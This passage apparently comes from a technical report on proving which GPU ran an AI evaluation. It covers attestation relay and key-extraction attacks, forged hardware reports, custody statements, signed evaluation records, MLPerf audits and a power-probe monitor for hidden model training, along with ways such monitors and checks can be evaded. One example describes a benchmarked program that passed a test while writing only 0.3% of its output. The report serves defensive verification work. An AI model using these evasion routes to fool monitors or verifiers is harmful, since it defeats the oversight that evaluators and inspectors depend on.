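The audit also found that Meta's reports failed the freshness condition. They contained no timestamp or random number from the client, so an attacker who broke into one CVM once could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta fixed this by adding a random number from each client's connection. Freshness is the easiest of the four conditions to restore because it requires only this random number, called a nonce.

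### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

The hardest condition to establish is that the chip that signed the attestation also ran the evaluation. If a dishonest host relays the nonce to a genuine H100 elsewhere, every signature is valid and every measurement is correct. A longer nonce or a stronger signature wouldn't help, because the host hasn't forged anything.

The usual remedy is to tie the evidence to the connection it arrives over. Most encrypted connections on the internet use TLS, which begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. In attested TLS, the CVM puts a value from this connection into the report that the processor signs. If the report arrives over a different connection, the value should not match.

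*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection during the handshake. They use a random number from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or a combination of these. The paper models each one in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol. None of the seven reliably ties the evidence to the connection that later carries the data, so a client could accept evidence from one machine while talking to another.

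According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, the attacker must first extract the short-lived private key that the server uses for the connection. With that key, the attacker can impersonate the server even though the signed report is genuine. Sardar and colleagues argue that preventing a relay requires tying the evidence to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. They recommend attesting after the handshake, once the two sides have agreed on such a secret.

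Several developers have accepted the finding. Cocos AI, a maker of confidential-computing software for AI, published a warning in March 2026. In July, a draft standard was withdrawn, and the owners of an industry group's implementation shut the project down. The software company Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September. At that point, Sardar and colleagues still considered two systems vulnerable, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's. Meta had solved the replay problem that Trail of Bits found by using a random number, but a fresh report can still come from another machine.

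Sources differ on how serious this is. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research broke one way of building a protocol and left attestation itself intact. Sakurai argues that if the software in the CVM is sound, extracting the key takes a physical attack, so a guarded data centre is enough protection. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can also leak through software, for example when a faulty random-number generator makes them predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had this type of fault.

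Whether attestation holds for an evaluation depends on who controls the program in the CVM. In a rental, the program belongs to the tenant, so a dishonest host would have to break into the CVM to get the key. A company that submits a score to a leaderboard may have written the program itself, and could then give the key to another machine. The leaderboard can prevent this by accepting only programs it has inspected and whose measurements it knows.

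In CENSUS's test on Google Cloud, the processor signed a report containing the client's nonce and a hash of the server's certificate. CENSUS collected the report before opening the connection, so the results for attestation during the handshake don't apply directly. But the test depends on the same kind of key, and anyone who obtained the certificate's private key could still impersonate the CVM.

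A simpler attack works without a relay. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that an attacker can divert a connection from one genuine CVM to another in two attested-TLS protocols, one of them Intel's. If both CVMs run the same software, their measurements are identical and the client doesn't detect the switch. This matters to an evaluator because CVMs with identical measurements can have different GPUs. As long as the CVM is honest, the evaluator should be able to detect the switch by requesting the GPU's token over the same connection as the evaluation and comparing the token's ueid (the chip's identity number) with the one on record.

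With several GPUs, more of the path is hidden from the tenant. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes servers with B300 GPUs in which the host manages the switches between the GPUs and can divide them among tenants. A tenant can check the processor's evidence, the GPUs' confidential mode and whether the switches appear healthy, but can't yet get signed evidence of the program that manages the switches, its settings or the routes it has set up.

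### Tying the evidence to one machine

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence about where the processor is. It combines the processor's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server that records what the machine loads at start-up and signs the record. A cloud provider can also give each virtual machine a virtual TPM. The provider certifies the TPM's key, so a valid signature shows that the TPM belongs to that provider.

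DCEA checks in two ways that the two reports describe the same machine. The CVM puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into the report that the processor signs, so a TPM report from another server would be signed with a key that doesn't match the hash. The start-up measurements also appear in both reports and have to agree. For instance, the measurement of the operating system's kernel is in registers 2 to 5 of the virtual TPM and in one of the four runtime registers in Intel's report.

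When the tenant doesn't trust the hypervisor, DCEA uses another Intel technology that measures the hypervisor as it starts. The TPM then makes its key available only if the hypervisor is an approved version. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach add that DCEA sets time limits on replies, which makes a long relay noticeable.

Rezabek and colleagues built DCEA on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors. AMD's reports don't contain the runtime measurements DCEA needs. According to Sakurai, getting a report takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one, which is negligible for an evaluation that takes hours.

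DCEA still requires trust in Intel and in the cloud provider, which must guard its servers and issue correct certificates. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own machines. This argument is persuasive for Google, but less so for a marketplace seller who can return under a new name. The measurements DCEA compares describe firmware and software, so the tenant still depends on the CVM to check the GPU.

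Composite attestation puts the processor's and the GPU's results into one token, but two valid results don't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. Intel, for instance, collects the two pieces of evidence independently for its composite service. The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". A tenant who wants to rule out a GPU report borrowed from another machine should insist on "true" and ask how the verifier established it.

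Under the draft's basic rule, a user should release secrets only if every component passes and all of them are bound together. The operator has to prevent anyone from plugging in another GPU after set-up. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't exchange confidential data over NVLink, so an evaluation that spreads one model over eight GPUs seems to fall outside its basic scenario. The tenant has to trust the verifier as well as Intel and NVIDIA. The May 2026 version was an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 22 November.

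The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from the PCIe industry group PCI-SIG, secures the connection between the processor and the GPU. Under TDISP, the CVM first checks the device's certificates and measurements. The device then locks its configuration, the two ends encrypt the link, and the CVM allows the device to use its protected memory directly. If the host later changes the configuration, the device leaves its trusted state and stops handling protected data. A host therefore shouldn't be able to present an H100 to the CVM and then substitute another card.

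NVIDIA's existing confidential mode offers part of this through the encrypted session. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describes a set-up in which encrypted data passes through a buffer outside the CVM's protected memory. TDISP would remove the need for this buffer and make the processor enforce the GPU's assignment. The tenant would still have to trust the makers of both chips. TDISP also can't protect against a stolen processor key, because a host that can forge the processor's report can describe a correctly locked GPU that isn't there.

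A statement of physical custody addresses the TEE.fail problem most directly. The organisation that guards the servers signs a list of their processors' identity numbers, and the verifier checks that the number in a processor's report is on the list. Someone who steals a key from a processor at home can still forge reports, but the manufacturer's certificate for that key identifies that processor, which isn't on the list. Sakurai's version, TEE Anchor, adds about 5 milliseconds to each check.

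| Scheme | Who makes the statement | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, through a signing key for each registered cloud provider | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner of the machine | Intel |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of organisations, by majority vote | Those that members have inspected |

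According to the Ritual employee's post, Microsoft's Azure signs a statement of this kind for its CVMs, while Google Cloud and the hosting company OVH did not, though Google was working on one. The post also describes Intel's tools as unreleased, but Sakurai reports that Intel now ships them with its attestation software. The Proof of Cloud Alliance relies on people visiting data centres to inspect each processor, which is slow.

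All these schemes depend on the signer's records being correct. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could take a listed machine out of its data centre, and the machine would keep passing verification until the statement expired or the provider updated its list. Intel's scheme partly addresses this for machines that change hands, because a factory reset gives the processor a new identity number and old statements no longer apply to it.

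A custody statement is also weak evidence if the party under suspicion signs it. A company that runs a benchmark in its own building can truthfully state that it controls the server, but that control could let it tamper with the evaluation. A leaderboard would need a statement from somebody else, such as a cloud provider with no interest in the score.

None of the four schemes in the table lists GPUs. A provider could sign a list of its GPUs' ueids in the same way, which would let a tenant check that a report came from a card in the provider's building. The list wouldn't show which of those cards ran the evaluation.

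### Stealing secrets and selling a cheaper GPU

Most of this research is about attackers who want secrets, such as private messages or model weights. The risks and rewards are different for a seller who passes off a cheaper GPU as a better one. The seller has to keep up the deception for as long as the tenant uses the machine, while a thief needs to succeed only once and may leave no trace in the results. A slow card also stays slow when its report is forged, so its speed may reveal the deception.

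The gain is also smaller. Suppose that a seller spends *C* dollars on defeating the processor's attestation and keeps one genuine H100, at *h* dollars per hour, to sign reports for *n* cheaper cards. If each cheaper card saves *s* dollars per hour, the fraud starts to pay after

*C* / (*ns* − *h*) hours.

If, in round numbers, *C* = $1,000, *h* = $2 and *s* = $1, a seller with one cheap card loses money, because it would earn more by renting out the H100. With 50 cheap cards, it recovers the $1,000 in about 21 hours. The real cost would be higher, since $1,000 covers only equipment, not skilled work, and the seller also risks losing its customers. So forging attestation seems profitable mainly for sellers with many cards.

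The seller's borrowed reports all come from one H100, so they all contain the same ueid. A single tenant wouldn't notice, but a marketplace or leaderboard that collects the tokens would find one chip apparently doing 50 jobs at once. The seller can't hide this by changing the ueid, because that would break the chip's signature.

Timed tests make the fraud even harder, because one H100 can't finish 50 simultaneous memory tests in time. If the host instead relayed the whole evaluation to an H100, the evaluation would run on the type of GPU the tenant paid for.

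Some weaknesses that threaten confidentiality hardly matter for verifying which GPU ran an evaluation. Meta notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM or its NVLink traffic to other GPUs. Someone who tapped either could read a model's data, but doing so wouldn't make an A100 sign as an H100. An evaluator with private test questions also has to guard against leaks, because a host that reads the questions can prepare the answers.

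How well signed attestation holds against a dishonest host depends more on the host's physical access to the servers than on its motive. A reseller that rents servers in someone else's data centre can't use TEE.fail. It needs a flaw like Fabricked, and a tenant can close the known ones by insisting on current firmware. Against that host, signed attestation is strong evidence of the chip's design and identity. A host that runs its own data centre can defeat the processor's protection for about the price of a gaming graphics card. The tenant then has to rely on a statement from someone else about who has had custody of the hardware, or on how fast the work runs.

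Many sellers won't need to attack the attestation. They can offer ordinary containers without it, as most marketplaces do, or lower the power limit of a genuine H100, since the signed report doesn't cover that setting.

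## Tying hardware evidence to an evaluation result

A tenant can verify a GPU correctly and still publish a wrong result, because the check and the benchmark are separate programs. A dishonest host can run the check on a genuine H100 and the benchmark on a cheaper card. Even an honest host may change the card's condition between the two runs, for example by letting a second tenant use it.

NVIDIA's attestation normally leaves this gap open. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the user switches the GPU to its ready state only after the verifier has checked its certificates and measurements. All the signed evidence therefore dates from before the first question of the evaluation.

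A second tenant who arrives after the check can badly distort timing results. *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write short GPU programs and keep the fastest. When eight timing jobs shared a GPU, the measured times were 1.5 to 3.2 times their normal values. In one comparison, the faster program took 49.0 microseconds and the slower one 50.3 when each ran alone. With 64 agents at work, the faster program took 53.9 and the slower one 49.3, so an agent would have kept the wrong program. Sharing reversed six of the ten comparisons in that set. Averaging more runs doesn't fix this, because other tenants' work nearly always adds time.

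KREX solves the problem if the host cooperates. While one program is being timed, KREX blocks other tenants' new work, waits for their existing work to finish and freezes their processes. With these steps, the measured time of programs longer than 10 milliseconds rose by no more than 0.30% in 95% of cases. A tenant can't tell from outside whether the host takes these steps.

### One session from check to result

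The remedy is to run the check and the benchmark in one session. For an H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the steps could be as follows.

1. The tenant settles the program, model, questions and settings, and records a hash of each.
2. The tenant sends a nonce *N*. The CVM creates a key for the session, and the processor signs a report that contains *N* and a hash of the public half of that key.
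3. Over the same connection, the GPU signs its own report on *N*. The tenant compares the chip's identity number with earlier records, takes the preflight readings and runs a timed memory test.
4. Only then does the tenant send the questions. During the run, the CVM logs clock speeds, power and the slowdown counters.
5. After the last answer, the GPU signs a second report on a new nonce *N*′.
6. The CVM signs the whole record with the session key.

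The second nonce is a hash of the first nonce and the answers:

*N*′ = *H*(*N*, answers).

Nobody can know *N*′ before the answers exist, so the second report must come after the run. The first must come before the run, because the tenant withheld the questions until that report arrived. The tenant can compute *N*′ itself from the answers.

The signed record then contains

*N*, first report, *H*(program), *H*(model), *H*(questions), log, *H*(answers), second report.

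If both reports identify the same chip, the host can't have permanently replaced the card during the evaluation. A temporary swap would break the encrypted session between the driver and the GPU, which the CVM should detect. The log records changes of state, such as a lower power limit, that neither report would show. This all assumes that the CVM is genuine and that the GPU is attached to it.

### Attested evaluations

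Researchers have built parts of this procedure, so far mostly without a GPU. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that concerns model cards, the short documents in which developers state properties such as a model's accuracy. A developer runs the accuracy test inside an SGX enclave, and the processor signs a hash of the test program together with data from that program, such as the score and hashes of the model and test set. A verifier who knows the program can conclude that this model earned this score on this data. The same method can link a single answer to the model and input that produced it.

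Duddu and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, but rejected them because they require too much computation. Training logistic regression, a very simple model, with a proof took 72 seconds for one pass through about 262,000 records.

The enclave runs ordinary software through a tool called Gramine, which hashes "trusted" files into the enclave's measurement but lets the program read "allowed" files without any check. If a benchmark's settings are in an allowed file, the host can change them without changing the signed measurement. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in Meta's system.

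*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language-model benchmarks in which the developer won't reveal the model and the auditor won't reveal the questions. Both send encrypted files to a protected machine, which runs the benchmark and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, audit program and questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that earned the score.

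The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using only the server's processor. The comparison with a GPU used the uncompressed model. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| | Enclave | Similar processor without an enclave | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
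| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the processor without an enclave. At the listed prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The score also comes from a compressed model run on a processor, so it is weak evidence of what a customer would get from a GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal GPU use. That estimate may be too high, since Asad and Grunseid measured losses of under 1% to 39% on B200s. The published protocol leaves out protection against replayed evidence, which a real system would have to add.

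*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar signed report for a language model that scores grant applications. The report covers the software, weights, prompt and scoring rules, and includes a nonce and a timestamp. The agency publishes the expected hashes in a public log when it adopts the policy, so it can't redefine the correct configuration after seeing the scores. A leaderboard could do the same for hardware by requiring submitters to register the GPU model, driver release and power limit before the run. Otherwise, a submitter could try several machines and report only the one that did best.

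### Records without a signing chip

Many rentals can't produce a signed GPU report, but a tenant can still make the record hard to alter later. Alpay and Başaran (2026) do this with linked hashes in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. They store each measurement with its settings, clock speed, temperature and power, and identify it by its hash. Each derived figure, such as a median, lists the hashes of the measurements behind it. Each number printed in the paper refers to one of these figures, and a single root hash covers them all. If someone edits one reading, its hash changes, and so does every hash that depends on it. A reader can check the archive of 240 measurements without a GPU or an internet connection.

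The raw log of an overnight run can be large, but a verifier can check a summary instead. In Alpay and Alpay's topology certificates, for example, the summary doesn't grow with the length of the run.

Alpay and Başaran also check the arithmetic with the matrix test that Monfared and colleagues use. Given a claimed product *C* of matrices *A* and *B*, they compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx* for random vectors *x*. To allow for rounding, they accept differences up to three times the largest seen in correct products. For 16-bit numbers, this limit was 0.0006. Flipping a single bit in a correct product raised the difference to 0.0020, so the check rejected it.

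The archive publishes the seed for *x* so that readers can repeat the check, but someone who knows *x* can add an error *E* to the product for which *Ex* = 0, and the check won't detect it however large it is. Alpay and Başaran corrupted a product by 50% this way, and it passed. They then derived *x* from a hash of the claimed product, so that any change to the product also changes *x*. The corrupted product now failed the check with a discrepancy of 0.64, about a thousand times the limit.

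The archived record protects the calculation better than it protects the hardware claim. When Alpay and Başaran tried to reproduce a retired graphics card's record on an H200, all 20 rounding levels matched within tolerance, but none of the 8 speeds did. Rounding levels that are similar on two different architectures can't show which GPU produced them. The speeds do depend on the GPU, but a reader can't check them from the archive. Alpay and Başaran write that the record depends on an honest host machine and should be combined with a hardware signing key.

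Checking the output is still worthwhile, because a speed measured on the correct GPU can be meaningless. Agarwal and colleagues found a program that seemed to run 283 times faster than the standard one. It had written only 0.3% of its output, but the benchmark's test accepted the result because the correct values were all close to zero.

*pytest-gpu-proof* (Plancher, 2026) gives software developers a simpler kind of record. Online services that test code automatically charge extra for GPUs, so the tool lets developers run the GPU tests on their own machines. It writes a receipt with the outcome and duration of each test, the version of the code, a hash of the source files and the GPU that the machine reported. It signs the receipt with the developer's SSH key, which many programmers already use to log in to servers. After each later change, a server without a GPU recomputes the hash and rejects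 the receipt if the code no longer matches, a test failed or the receipt is too old.

The tool catches forgotten test reruns, which Plancher considers the main problem in practice. It isn't meant to stop fraud. Plancher writes that "a dishonest signer can sign anything", and *GLASS* (2026), which presents a linear-algebra library tested with the tool, adds that a receipt doesn't prove the named GPU ran the tests. A project can limit the signers to people it trusts. For an evaluator who is only worried about mistakes, a receipt takes little effort and is probably sufficient, since it ties the hardware readings to the exact code and results.

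### Peer review and audits

MLPerf, a family of speed benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, relies mainly on disclosure and competition. Submitters fill in a system file that names the accelerator and states how many were used, their memory size and how they are connected. The clock frequency is optional, and the 2024 rules list no field for a serial number or power limit. Submitters therefore make a class claim and part of a state claim, but no device claim.

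Submitters must also provide enough code for others to reproduce the result. Each submitter reviews at least one rival's submission and can object to it. The submitters vote on disputes they can't settle by discussion. The review committee may waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%.

Some submissions also undergo an audit. Under Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines*, last updated in October 2022, the auditor logs in to the submitter's machine or dictates commands over a shared screen. The auditor compares the hardware and driver version with the system file, then reruns some of the benchmarks and expects results within 2% of the originals. This takes between four hours and several days. To check whether the software has stored the answers in advance, the auditor can ask the submitter to damage the model, for instance by removing a layer. A system without stored answers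 should then run at a similar speed but give bad answers.

The audit checks the hardware and reruns the benchmark on the same machine, which most of the other methods don't do. But the auditor reads the hardware details from a machine the submitter controls, with the submitter's help. A company that had changed its software to report an H200 as an H100 might pass the inspection and would then reproduce its inflated score.

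Results from other companies are harder to fake. In the April 2026 MLPerf round, nine of AMD's partners submitted results on AMD's GPUs that were within 4% of AMD's own, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. AMD's *Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for repeating its results on other vendors' servers. The partners sell AMD hardware and aren't neutral, but nine companies are unlikely to have all used cards mislabelled in the same way.

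AMD also cited newer results that missed the deadline. Companies may advertise such figures, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a footnote saying that MLCommons hasn't verified them.

In one submission from that round, Dell and MangoBoost combined three models of AMD GPU at sites in the United States and Korea to produce a single speed, so a verifier would have to check all three models in two countries.

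### Rerunning on the evaluator's own hardware

An evaluator who has the model and the right GPU can repeat the evaluation instead of relying on most of this evidence. For a small model, the computing cost is low. At the prices that Schnabl and colleagues report, an evaluation of 10 million tokens would cost $12 and take about 14 hours on the L40S, compared with $580 and 63 days in their enclave. The harder part is getting a GPU that the evaluator can trust, since a card rented from another provider would need to be verified too. But two unrelated providers probably won't misreport their cards in the same way.

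A rerun gives a new result to use in place of the original, but it doesn't show which machine produced the original. For accuracy scores, a rerun is usually enough. If the new score on a couple of thousand questions is within about a percentage point of the old one, it hardly matters which GPU ran the original evaluation.

Rerunning a speed benchmark shows whether the declared card can reach the declared figure. Suppose a company reports a speed for an H100 that is 43% above what the evaluator's own H100 achieves with the same software. Golden and colleagues found that cards of one model differ by at most about 14% on the same work, so the company probably used a faster card, such as an H200. The company could slow that card down during a timed hardware test, but slowing it during the benchmark would remove the speed advantage it wanted. A rerun would not reveal an exaggeration of 10%, because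 cards of the same model can differ by that much.

Attested evaluation is most useful, despite its overhead, when the evaluator can't rerun a model because its developer keeps it secret. A rerun elsewhere also helps only indirectly when a tenant wants to know whether a provider delivered the promised card, because it shows what that card should have done.

### Measuring the GPU's supply current

Nearly all the evidence a tenant collects comes through the host's software or from chips in the host's possession. A probe on the power cable can observe the GPU from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the cable feeding an H200 NVL and measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The study is about international agreements on AI, under which an inspector would use the probe to check whether a company that claims to be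 only running a model is secretly training one.

The inspector first records the permitted work, which in this study was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. A program learns the pattern of the current during that work from 25 features of each five-second window, and is given no examples of training. The threshold is set so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of permitted work exceed it. In continuous use, the windows start one second apart, and an alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

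Kimpson hid training in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work or running both at once. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that alternated with token generation, typically after 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false-alarm rate is less certain than it sounds, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and the test day included only about 29 minutes of permitted token generation. No false alarms occurred in those 29 minutes, but the true rate could still be as high as six an hour.

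The method depends on honest recordings. When they left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. The failure was worse when Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, because the monitor then detected none of the best-hidden training and no alarm revealed the fault. Kimpson therefore recommends regularly testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles permitted work.

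An alarm shows that the GPU did something undeclared, but not which model of GPU it is. The method could help an evaluator detect a second tenant training a model on the same card. It might also expose a relay, because a monitor whose recordings contained only token generation would raise an alarm if the card sat idle when it was supposed to be running the evaluation. Kimpson didn't test this use.

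The study covers one GPU and one small model with 168 million parameters, and none of the hidden training was designed to evade the detector. It also assumes that the operator can't touch the probe. A remote tenant can't install one, so the method suits a leaderboard or regulator that can send someone to the site and protect the equipment afterwards.

### What an alarm means

Even a good test produces many false accusations when misreporting is rare. Suppose an evaluator tests 10,000 rented GPUs, of which 2% are misreported. The test catches 95% of the misreported ones and gives a false alarm for 1% of the others:

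200 × 0.95 = 190 true alarms

9,800 × 0.01 = 98 false alarms

190 / (190 + 98) ≈ 66%.

About two in three alarms therefore indicate real misreporting. This assumes a misreporting rate of 2%, which is only an illustration. If the rate were 0.2%, there would be 19 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only 16% of alarms would be right. The sensible response to an alarm is to test again or ask for another card.

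The calculation also assumes that dishonest hosts don't adapt to the test. A host that knows how the test works can keep adjusting its method until it passes. Kimpson cites Rahman and Tajdari's earlier classifier for detecting hidden training, which reached 98% in ordinary tests but caught only 43% of the training disguised by a previously unseen method. The table shows what happens if some of the misreporting hosts adapt and always pass.

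| Misreporting hosts that adapt | An alarm is correct | A GPU that passes is misreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.1% |
| Half | 49% | 1.1% |
| All | 0% | 2.0% |

In the last row the test does harm. A pass tells the evaluator nothing, and every alarm accuses an honest host.

Adding a second test could solve both problems if it were independent of the first, but tests on one machine rarely are. With two independent tests of this quality, the host would be misreporting in 99.5% of cases where both raised an alarm, and a misreporting host would pass both with a probability of only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. In practice, a genuine card that has overheated will be slow in both tests, and a host that beats the first with an altered driver can often beat the second the same way. A misreporting host's chance of passing both may therefore be close to 5%.

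Alpay and Başaran put the same hidden error into four matching copies of one result. The copies still agreed, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

Different kinds of tests can share a weakness. For example, a host that relays its challenges to one genuine H100 may pass both a signature check and a timed test. A second test adds the most assurance when someone other than the host controls it, such as a rerun on another company's hardware or a probe that an inspector guards.

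### The least evidence to require

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the most capable opponent it considers plausible. When a company submits its own score, the last row applies, but rerunning the evaluation is better if the company will share the model.

| Opponent | Least evidence to require | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Preflight readings before and after the run, slowdown counters during it, and a signed receipt that keeps them with the code and results | Another tenant may slow the card between readings |
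| Dishonest host that controls the software | A CVM with current firmware, signed GPU reports before and after the run over the same connection, and a memory and speed test timed by the evaluator; without a CVM, a rerun on a trusted card | The host may lower the power limit slightly or use an unknown flaw in the processor |
| Dishonest host with physical access | A rerun on hardware the evaluator controls; if that is impossible, the signed reports and timed test plus an independent party's statement that it guards the server | A rerun doesn't identify the original card, and the independent party may be wrong about the server |
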